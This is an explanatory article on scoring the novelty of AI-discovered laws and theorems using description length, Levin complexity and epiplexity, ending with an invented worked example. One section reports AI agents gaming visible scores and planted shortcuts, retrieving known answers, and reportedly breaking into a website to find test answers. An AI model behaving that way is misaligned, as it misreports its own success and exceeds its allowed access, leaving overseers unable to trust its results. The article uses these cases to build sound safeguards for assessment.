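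van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, shows how a few good restrictions shrink the search. He had worked on the conjecture since 1985 and wanted to know how someone could have found the map without AI. He took x + x²y + x³z as the third component, because it has x as a factor and no component of an invertible map can be factored. He then made the other two components linear in z and kept choosing the simplest form that the equations allowed. After about eight such choices only six unknown numbers remained, and he could solve for them by hand. The result was Alpöge's map with rescaled coordinates.

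If each choice takes 5 bits, van den Essen's route takes about 40 bits plus some algebra, compared with 224 bits for the formula. This estimate is rough and benefits from hindsight. Van den Essen's first choice copied a revealing feature of the third component of Alpöge's map, which his former student Stefan Maubach had pointed out to him. Nobody had this hint before Alpöge announced the map. Gao reports that an infinite family of further counterexamples followed within a day, so B was also changing quickly.

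### Hintikka's two kinds of information

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka worked on the same problem in logic around 1970. Philosophers commonly held that a valid deduction adds no information, because its conclusion is already contained in its premises. Hintikka called it a scandal that they could not say what people gain from deduction.

His answer used the most detailed descriptions of the world that a logical language allows with a limited number of nested phrases such as "for every" and "there is". For each limit, or depth, there are finitely many such descriptions. Some contradict themselves, but this may become visible only when a logician rewrites them at a greater depth. Depth information excludes all the contradictory descriptions from the start, while surface information excludes only those whose contradictions have already been found.

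Suppose the axioms in B seem to leave eight equally likely descriptions open, and a proof then shows that six are impossible. The proof reduces the uncertainty from 3 bits to 1, so it adds 2 bits of surface information. It adds no depth information, because B already excluded those six. In these terms, K(x|y) assumes the receiver has already drawn every conclusion.

Surface information depends on the depth of the logical analysis, so a score based on it has to state that depth. Depth information does not require choosing a depth, but no program can calculate it in general, because no program can decide for every description whether it is consistent. Surface information is also a poor measure of effort, because an easy step and a very hard one can each rule out six of eight descriptions, so both count as 2 bits.

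### Levin's measure

Leonid Levin proposed counting running time along with length. The Levin complexity of x given y is

Kt(x|y) = the minimum of |p| + log₂ t

over all programs p that print x from y, where |p| is the program's length in bits and t is the number of steps it takes. Each doubling of the running time adds one bit.

Suppose a 300-bit program searches for a proof, given B, and prints a 10,000-bit proof after 2⁶⁰ steps. The Kolmogorov complexity of the proof given B is then at most 300 bits. Levin's measure also adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time, which is 60 bits here, so the search program's total is 360 bits. A program that contains the whole proof and prints it would total a little over 10,000 bits, because printing is fast and adds few bits. The search program is therefore still a much better description under Levin's measure.

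Levin's measure can also be used to score an idea that speeds up a search. Suppose a mathematician finds a lemma that takes 25 bits to state and reduces the search to 2³⁰ steps. The total is now 300 + 25 + 30 = 355 bits. The lemma removes 30 bits of running time and adds 25 bits of text, so it shortens the total by a net 5 bits, even though it follows from the axioms and was therefore already implied by B.

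The measure removes the paradox for the blind search through all proofs. Finding an n-bit proof that way takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, which adds about n bits to the score, so the search is no better than writing the proof out. Likewise, for the Jacobian counterexample, trying all 224-bit strings adds at least 224 bits for time, so the map's score stays near 224 unless someone knows a better method. If van den Essen's 40 bits of choices lead to a calculation of 2³⁰ steps, the score falls to about 70.

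Levin's complexity is closely related to Levin search. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes how this method runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of length |p| a share of the time proportional to 2^−|p|. A program that needs t steps on its own therefore finishes after about 2^|p| × t steps in total, and the logarithm of that is |p| + log₂ t. In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026), a new posting of a 1984 paper, Levin states that searching for solutions in order of increasing Kt is the fastest method for any search problem, within a constant factor. That factor can be enormous, and would be about 2³⁰⁰ in the example with the 300-bit program.

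The measure has two weaknesses for an assessor. First, the logarithm gives time very little weight. If Kepler's law replaces a simulation of a million steps with a formula of ten operations, the gain is about 17 bits, less than the 28 bits needed to write the law out. Second, Kt can never be much larger than the length of the text, so a 28-bit law scores at most a few bits more than 28, even if it took a century to find.

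Kt counts steps, so faster computers don't change it. But people who ask whether a result was hard to reach are usually thinking of time or money. A search of 2⁶⁰ steps takes 34 years on a processor that runs 2³⁰ (about a billion) steps a second. If the assessor adds the logarithm of the time in seconds, rather than of the number of steps, the search adds 30 bits on that processor and none on a machine that finishes in one second. A thousandfold increase in speed lowers every such score by about 10 bits.

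One can also fix the time limit in advance and ignore any program that exceeds it. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) contrasts this version, written Kᵗ, with Levin's. Kᵗ is easier to explain, but a small change in the time limit can change its value abruptly. If the 300-bit search is the only shortcut to the 10,000-bit proof, the proof's Kᵗ is about 10,000 bits with a limit just below 2⁶⁰ steps and 300 bits with a limit just above it.

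### Epiplexity

Levin's measure does not include the difficulty of finding the best program. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) starts from an observer who has only the data and limited computation. One of its examples is AlphaZero, which learned to play chess from the rules alone. The trained network has tens of millions of parameters and plays better than any person, but by Kolmogorov's measure it contains almost no information, because the rules fit into a few hundred bytes and the training program is also short.

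Their definition is a two-part code with a time limit. For data X, consider every program P that assigns probabilities to possible data within T steps, and choose the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where E is the average over the data that the source might produce. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of X, written S_T(X). It measures the structure that the observer can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this observer. In the terms used for laws, the epiplexity is the description length of the best law that the observer can afford to run. Finzi and colleagues also define a conditional version, in which the program receives a fixed text as a free input, and an assessor could use B as that text.

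Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate the length from the loss curve, a record of the surprisal of each new piece of data during training. Let P_i be the network just before it sees the item Z_i, and P_M the network at the end. The estimate is

|P| ≈ Σ (log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i))

This is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the surprisal falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over the first million tokens and then stays at 3, the area is a triangle of one million bits. The area is small for random data, because the curve never falls, and for very simple data, because it falls at once. Finzi and colleagues call this estimate crude and also use a stricter one, which counts the bits needed to train a second network on samples from the first. The stricter estimate takes 2 to 10 times longer to compute,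 and the crude one is typically several times larger.

Finzi and colleagues ran one experiment with cellular automata. A row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, changes step by step, and a fixed rule sets the next value of each cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so naming one takes 8 bits. They trained language models to predict the row 48 steps ahead and estimated the information in 100 million tokens of results. The models learned rule 15 almost immediately. With rule 30 they made no progress, so the results looked random and had almost no epiplexity. With rule 54 they improved slowly throughout training, and the epiplexity was high. All the results can be computed from the starting rows and the 8-bit rule, so for all three rules the conditional Kolmogorov complexity of the results given the starting rows is at most 8 bits plus a constant.

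In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues had models predict rule 54 over 64 steps. Some models predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out 16 successive stages on the way. With little computation, the direct models did better, and their epiplexity rose as they apparently learned how patterns move along the row and collide. Above a certain compute budget, the models that wrote out the stages suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped. Finzi and colleagues think these models had probably learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. A law about colliding patterns would therefore be a real discovery for an observer with the smaller budget but of no use to one with the larger budget.

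The drop is an exception. Finzi and colleagues expect epiplexity to rise with computation on most natural data, because stronger observers usually find more structure and rarely have enough compute to simulate the underlying process. So for a law that follows from B, a larger compute budget can raise or lower the score.

Knowing the generating process matters in the same way. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the epiplexity of simulated market data can collapse when the learner receives the simulator's code and can run it within its compute budget. In particle physics, where the equations are public but their consequences are hard to compute, *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) argues that running a simulation turns implicit structure into a form that a learner with limited compute can use.

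Epiplexity explains well why people can learn from the consequences of rules they already know, but it is far too coarse to score a single law. The estimates are sums over millions of tokens and depend on the type of network and its training settings, so a difference of 45 bits would be indistinguishable from error. Epiplexity is better suited to comparing whole bodies of data, such as the outputs of two simulators.

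### Fanelli's value for a proof

Fanelli (2019), in *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge*, asks how much a proof is worth, given that a deductive system is "effectively a tautology". He measures knowledge by a quantity K, which is unrelated to Kolmogorov complexity. K is the uncertainty that an explanation removes, divided by the sum of the original uncertainty, the input data and the length of the theory.

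His example is Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Without a proof, someone who wants to know whether particular numbers solve the equation has to calculate. Fanelli treats each such question as 1 bit of uncertainty. If people ask it N times and the proof takes L bits, the score is

K = N / (N + L)

Suppose a complete formal version of Andrew Wiles's proof takes 10 million bits. The score is then 0.09 with a million questions and 0.99 with a billion. A proof of 100,000 bits would score 0.91 with a million questions. Fanelli concludes that the value of a theory rises with how often people use it and falls with its complexity.

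That is a reasonable measure of usefulness, but not of novelty or difficulty. A trivial theorem with a one-line proof scores close to 1 if people use it often, and a deep theorem with a long proof scores lower. Fanelli also takes L to be the length of the shortest description of the proof. By the search argument, that length is the same for every provable statement on the list, so Wiles's proof and the shorter one would get the same score. To tell them apart, the assessor has to require a proof that the receiver can unpack in a reasonable time, so the score again depends on a budget.

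The figure of 1 bit per question is also doubtful. Every answer is "no", so a baseline that learns from earlier answers would soon assign "no" a high probability. If it uses Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of another "no" after k in a row as (k + 1)/(k + 2), it needs only about 20 bits to encode a million answers. Against this baseline, Wiles's proof would save about 20 bits but take millions of bits to state. Its net saving would be heavily negative, even though the proof gave mathematicians a certainty that no number of checked cases could have given them.

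### Setting a budget for deduction

To include deduction in the baseline for a law of nature, an assessor can choose a standard program, such as a computer algebra system, and give it a fixed number of steps. A limit of 2⁵⁰ steps would take 13 days on a processor that runs a billion steps a second. If the program derives the law from B within the limit, the assessor reports the law as a consequence of B and counts only the bits needed to pick it out, which is 7 for Kepler's law. Otherwise the assessor counts the law's full length. The program shouldn't be a language model trained on recent text, because such a model might recall the law instead of deriving it.

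A theorem usually has no measurements to compress, so net saving is of little help. Two other numbers are more informative. The first is the number of bits needed to pick out the statement, given a dated list of open problems. The second is the logarithm of the number of steps that the best available search needs to settle it. For the Jacobian counterexample, the first number is about 10. The second is more than 224 with blind search and far less with the methods published since July. Both numbers should be reported with a date, and the second also with the name of the search program, because a later assessor with a better program would report a smaller number for the same theorem.

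## Assessing a system that knows how it is scored

Once the maker of an AI system knows that a long description length for a law counts as novelty and a large net saving in description length counts as success, both numbers become targets. The system, its operator or the assessor can raise them without discovering anything, even if nobody intends to deceive. They can write a known formula in a longer form, choose the code after the law is known, or leave the best existing law out of the baseline. NIST, the US standards agency, argues that a measurement is no longer valid when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood or intended.

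### Evidence that AI systems exploit visible scores

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI agents tables of data and asked them to improve a prediction score on a public test set. Each table contained a planted shortcut. In one task, every reading came from a numbered source, such as a device, and each source had its own random offset. The same sources appeared in the training and test data, so an agent could look up the offsets instead of predicting from the measured features. Doing so raised the public score but didn't help with predictions for new sources.

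Two language models acting as judges classed 57.1 percent of all runs as exploiting a shortcut, and 82.5 percent of the runs on the task with offsets. An explicit warning against such methods lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Hidden data without the shortcut exposed the problem. On the two tasks with numerical targets, the typical error of the exploiting runs was about 1.0 higher on the hidden data than on the public data, compared with 0.01 for the other runs. (The judges had seen these errors, so the gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts.)

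Description length offers some protection here, because a law that relies on 100 offsets has to include them, which adds 400 bits to its description length at 4 bits each. But another shortcut was to copy the answer from a nearly identical row of the training data, and a rule for doing that is very short if the receiver already has the training data. When an assessor tests a law on new readings, the receiver should therefore have only the formula and its constants.

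Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found similar behaviour outside data analysis. In one of their eight settings, they told a model which wrong answer to a multiple-choice question would earn the most points. Every model they tested exploited the scoring rule at least sometimes in most settings. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which raised the rate of exploitation by 32 to 170 percent.

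A model may do what a grader rewards because it seeks reward or because it believes the user wants the same thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) separates these explanations by making the model believe that the two conflict, for example that the grader rewards one programming style and the user prefers another. Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that OpenAI's o3 model favoured the grader, and increasingly so as its training progressed.

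Rogero also describes a case that is close to recall. The coding company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark, and the reviewing model classified 63 percent of the successful ones as having retrieved a known solution instead of deriving it. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the website Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to their tests. The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models exploit scores more often. None of these tests used description length as the score, but they are a good reason to confirm a law with data that nobody measures until after the system commits to it, because the system can't look up results that don't exist yet.

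### Known formulas in disguise

Stoutemyer (2012), in *Can the Eureqa symbolic regression program, computer algebra and numerical analysis help each other?*, started with short formulas and deliberately disguised them. One of the results was

cos³x sin x + ½ cos³x sin x + 2 cos³x cos 2x sin x + ½ cos³x cos 4x sin x − (3/2) cos x sin³x − 2 cos x cos 2x sin³x − ½ cos x cos 4x sin³x

Every term contains either cos³x sin x or cos x sin³x, and the whole expression factors into

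(cos³x sin x − cos x sin³x) × (3/2 + 2 cos 2x + ½ cos 4x)

The first factor equals ¼ sin 4x and the second equals 4 cos⁴x, so the formula simplifies to cos⁴x sin 4x. The table shows how far three programs simplified it, counting 4 bits per symbol.

| Form | Symbols | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised formula | 89 | 356 |
| Maple: 4 sin x cos⁵x (2 cos²x − 1) | 18 | 72 |
| Mathematica: 2 (sin 3x − sin x) cos⁵x | 14 | 56 |
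| Eureqa: cos⁴x sin 4x | 9 | 36 |

Maple and Mathematica rearranged the algebra in less than a tenth of a second, but both stopped before fully simplifying the formula. Eureqa, a symbolic regression program, took between 3 seconds and several minutes. It used only a table of the formula's values, so the way the formula was written could not affect its result. An assessor can use the same method on any suspiciously long law. Even so, Stoutemyer found it hard to construct examples that both algebra programs failed to simplify fully.

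The disguise adds 320 bits to the law cost and subtracts 320 bits from the net saving. If the baseline already uses the known law, the disguised version therefore scores far below zero. The trick works only if the assessor looks at law cost alone, or if nobody recognizes the law and the baseline leaves it out.

Recognizing it can be difficult in principle. Two formulas are equivalent if their difference is zero everywhere, and Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide this for every formula built from ordinary arithmetic, π, the exponential, the sine and the absolute value. The sine is important here because sin(πx) is zero only when x is a whole number. This lets a formula encode whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide that for every equation.

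The problem is solvable for simpler formulas, such as polynomials. *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* used a set of operators too limited for Richardson's theorem to apply. It still relied on exact matches to a standard form and on manual inspection, which did not guarantee that it would catch every known formula.

Numerical tests catch most cases. In *ERBench*, Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) evaluate both formulas at 1,000 random points and check whether their difference or ratio is constant. They compared this with a symbolic check by computer algebra on formulas from the Feynman collection. They paired each formula with an equivalent version, made by expanding or factoring it, and with a different version, made by replacing a variable x with x + 1. Both checks classified every pair correctly. The numerical check took 0.03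 seconds on average and the symbolic check 2.55 seconds, so comparing a candidate with 1,000 listed formulas would take 30 seconds numerically or about 42 minutes symbolically.

The symbolic check can miss an equivalence, which would make a known law look new. The numerical check can produce a false match, for example if its tolerance is too loose to separate x² from x² + log x at large x. An assessor can use the numerical check to find possible matches and then examine those few algebraically.

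Laws written in unusual variables take more work to check. If a system writes a law in terms of 1/f and the list uses f, the formulas won't match until someone makes the substitution, and the constants may differ too. It helps to fit each listed formula to the values the candidate law gives, and to try reciprocals, squares and logarithms of the variables.

Two other methods save repeated effort. *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025) stores equivalent formulas together in a graph, but the method finds only the equivalences that its rewriting rules generate. *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (2025) proposes a list of accepted forms for each known equation. When a person recognizes a new form, it goes on the list, so nobody has to recognize it again.

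### Known ideas in new words

No numerical test can compare two ideas expressed in prose. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to examine 50 research documents written by AI: 36 new proposals on natural language processing and 14 that earlier studies had presented as examples of their systems' work. Previous reviewers had rated such proposals for novelty, but these experts had to assume plagiarism and look for the sources.

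The experts gave a document 5 points if its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and 4 points if it took a significant part of its method from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the source papers to check these scores. These researchers confirmed a score of 5 for 14 percent of the documents and a score of 4 for another 10 percent, so 24 percent were copied or closely borrowed. The share was 36 percent when Gupta and Pruthi included cases where they couldn't reach the researchers.

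One of the proposals described a "resonance graph", which was the weighted adjacency matrix from a published paper. The rest of its method also matched that paper, but reviewers in the earlier study had not noticed the overlap. An unfamiliar term raises the surprisal of a text without adding an idea. An assessor who measures a law's description length with a language model should therefore first restate the law in standard terms.

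The study shows that experts find more sources when told to look for them, but the instruction to assume plagiarism may have made them too suspicious. Source authors lowered four scores by 2 points or more. The study also had no human-written proposals for comparison, so it doesn't establish that AI systems borrow more than people do.

Software did worse at finding sources. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 known papers as new proposals. Two language models each identified about 89 percent of the copies when given the source alongside the proposal, but only 51 and 69 percent when they had to search for the source themselves. The commercial plagiarism detector Turnitin detected none of the 36 copies it was given.

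### Choices made after the fact

The rule that a false law saves k bits with probability at most 2^−k holds for a single code fixed in advance. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that Kraft's inequality applies to a single probability distribution, not to a family of them. The best member of a family, chosen after seeing the data, is therefore not a code by itself. An assessor who computes the net saving in several ways and reports the largest has the same problem.

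If there are M ways, each has a probability of at most 2^−k of saving k bits by luck. The probability that at least one of them does so is then at most

M × 2^−k = 2^−(k − log₂ M)

The guarantee holds again if the assessor subtracts log₂ M bits, the length of a pointer to one of the M options, from the best saving. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* gives a more general rule, in which the pointer to an option with weight π is −log₂ π bits long and the weights add up to at most 1. An assessor with a preferred code can give it a weight of 1/2, which makes its pointer 1 bit long, and divide the other half among the alternatives. The assessor has to fix the weights before anyone sees the results.

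If an assessor can choose among three formula collections, four codes and five tables of data, there are 60 possible combinations, so the assessor subtracts log₂ 60, or 5.9 bits, from the law's saving. This makes little difference to a saving of 147 bits, but it reduces a saving of 12 bits to 6.1 and raises the upper limit on the probability that the saving is due to luck from one in 4,000 to one in 68.

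Choosing individual readings takes many more bits. There are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ ways to drop 20 of 200 readings as outliers, so a free choice among them must be counted as 90 bits. A rule fixed in advance, such as discarding readings above the instrument's limit, adds no bits.

M should include every option that somebody tried, and any others they would have tried if the first ones had failed. It shouldn't include the candidate formulas, because the law's description length already covers the choice among them. Some choices have no natural M, such as adding a new symbol to the notation after seeing the law. In that case, the assessor has to write out the symbol's definition in the old notation. At 4 bits per symbol, defining a symbol that replaces a block of eight adds 32 bits.

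A result that depends on such choices usually changes a lot when a second assessor uses another reasonable code. It is therefore best to compute each number with several codes and report the least favourable value: the shortest description length of the law as evidence of novelty, and the smallest net saving as evidence that the law holds. Reporting the smallest saving needs no correction for trying several codes, because chance would have to inflate the saving under all of them at once.

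### Weak baselines

Leaving the best known law out of B turns existing knowledge into apparent savings. A similar problem is common in machine learning research. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed articles that used machine learning to solve equations from fluid mechanics. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat standard numerical methods, 60 (79 percent) had used a weak baseline. Some had compared a fast, rough solution with a slow, accurate one, and others had chosen an inefficient standard method. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method did better in seven.

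The articles with fair baselines tended to report smaller improvements, so an unusually large saving is a reason to check the baseline. The choice of baseline also matters in network analysis, where *Compression-based inference of network motif sets* (2023) warns that which patterns look significant can depend on the random network used for comparison.

Knowledge in the prompt can have the same effect. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) studied ShinkaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly improve computer programs. Its standard prompt for a circle-packing problem contained expert hints. The system reached its earlier record in all three runs with this prompt, but in one of three with a minimal prompt. They also tested a much simpler method, which showed a model a random selection of earlier programs that had worked and asked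 it for new ones. With a budget of $20 per problem, this method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems.

Rewriting one of the problems in a better form supplied by experts improved every method's result from 0.3521 to 0.3482, where lower is better. An assessor should therefore include both the hints and the formulation of the problem in B.

A simple control can reveal a weak baseline. The assessor takes a few laws from B, disguises them and sends them through the whole procedure as if they were new. Each should have a net saving of zero after simplification. If one scores well above zero, the baseline isn't using everything in B.

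### A complete assessment of an invented law

Everything in this example is invented, including the law, the readings and the bit counts. An AI system receives a table with 256 readings of R, the rate at which a liquid film drains from a vibrating plate. The table also lists the film's thickness h, its temperature T, and the vibration's frequency f and amplitude A.

Before the run, the assessor freezes B as a dated list of 1,000 formulas and publishes its fingerprint. The alphabet has sixteen symbols, so each takes 4 bits. The symbols are eight operations, the four variables, the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and a fitted parameter. As before, the flag 0 marks a listed formula, 10 marks a formula written out in full, and 11 marks an edit. With 256 readings, each fitted value takes ½ log₂ 256 = 4 bits.

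The system's operator suggests R = ah³ as the best known law, which leaves deviations with a spread of 20 units. An outside physicist finds a better law on the list, R = ah³e^(b/T), with a spread of 12 units. Encoding the deviations from this law takes 1,442 bits. The flag, the pointer and three fitted values (a, b and the spread) add 1 + 10 + 12 = 23 bits, for a baseline of 1,465 bits. The operator's law would have given a baseline of 1,650 bits, adding 185 bits to the savings of any new law.

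The system then submits

R = e^(k + 3 log h + b/T) × (1/f)² / ((1/f)² + c)

This has 25 symbols and would take 100 bits. Writing a for e^k and multiplying the top and bottom by f² gives

R = ah³e^(b/T) / (1 + cf²)

which has 18 symbols and takes 72 bits. None of the 1,000 listed formulas matches it numerically, the literature search finds nothing, and a computer algebra system fails to derive it from B within its fixed budget. The law leaves a spread of 8 units, so its deviations take 1,292 bits.

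The assessor computes the law cost under three priors. All three include 16 bits for the four fitted values.

- Written out in full, the law takes 2 bits for the flag and 72 for the symbols, so its cost is 90 bits.
- As an edit, it takes 2 bits for the flag, 10 for the pointer to the known law, 4 for the place of the change, 4 for the division and 28 for the seven symbols of 1 + cf². The law cost is 64 bits.
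- A base language model from another developer gives the formula a surprisal of 35 bits, averaging its probability over eight prompts fixed in advance. The law cost is 51 bits.

After seeing the law, the assessor chose one of eight ways to treat readings at the instrument's limit, so every net saving is reduced by 3 bits to account for that choice. The last column of the table, used to judge whether a saving could be due to luck, also uses the generous baseline and leaves out that baseline's 23 bits for selection and fitting.

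| Prior | Law cost | Net saving | Net saving, generous baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written out in full | 90 | 80 | 57 |
| Edit of a listed law | 64 | 106 | 83 |
| Language model | 51 | 119 | 96 |
| Range | 51 to 90 | 80 to 119 | 57 to 96 |

The known law takes 23 bits to describe, so the new one takes at least 28 bits more. If a law in B generated the readings, the probability of getting even the smallest saving, 57 bits, by luck is at most 2⁻⁵⁷.

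The assessor next tests for recall by withholding the readings. The system never produces the formula in 300 attempts, so its true success rate without them is probably below 1 percent. With the readings, it finds the formula in 13 of 20 attempts, and in 11 of 20 when the assessor hides the variable names. The system evidently needs the readings and hardly depends on the names.

Finally, the operator commits to the formula and its constants, and a second laboratory then takes 100 new readings at frequencies up to twice as high as before. The deviations from the new law now have a spread of 9 units, slightly more than the 8 assumed in its code, and the new readings take 524 bits. The known law, refitted to these readings without counting any bits for the refit, leaves a spread of 12 units and takes 563 bits. The new law therefore saves another 39 bits, and nothing is subtracted for stating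 it because those bits were already counted.

### Which numbers support which verdict

| Pattern | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The law cost falls to that of a listed law after simplification, and the net saving is about zero | Known law, possibly in disguise |
| The law cost is high and the net saving is negative under every prior | Unsupported formula |
| The net saving disappears with an independent baseline | The first baseline was too weak |
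| The net saving is positive under some priors and negative under others | Undecided until there are more data |
| The net saving is positive at first but not on new readings | Overfitting, leaked data or a regularity limited to the first data |
| The law is in the literature, the recall tests are negative, and the net saving is positive with the system's own knowledge as B | Rediscovery |
| The net saving is positive and confirmed, and nobody finds the law in the literature, but the system often produces it without data | New to public science, though the system may have had private knowledge or derived it from the prompt |
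| The same, but the system needs the data | New law relative to this B |

The drainage law fits the last row. But with 100 original readings instead of 256, the same formula and spreads would have given a net saving between −32 and +7 bits against the generous baseline, depending on the prior. The assessor would then have had to ask for more data.
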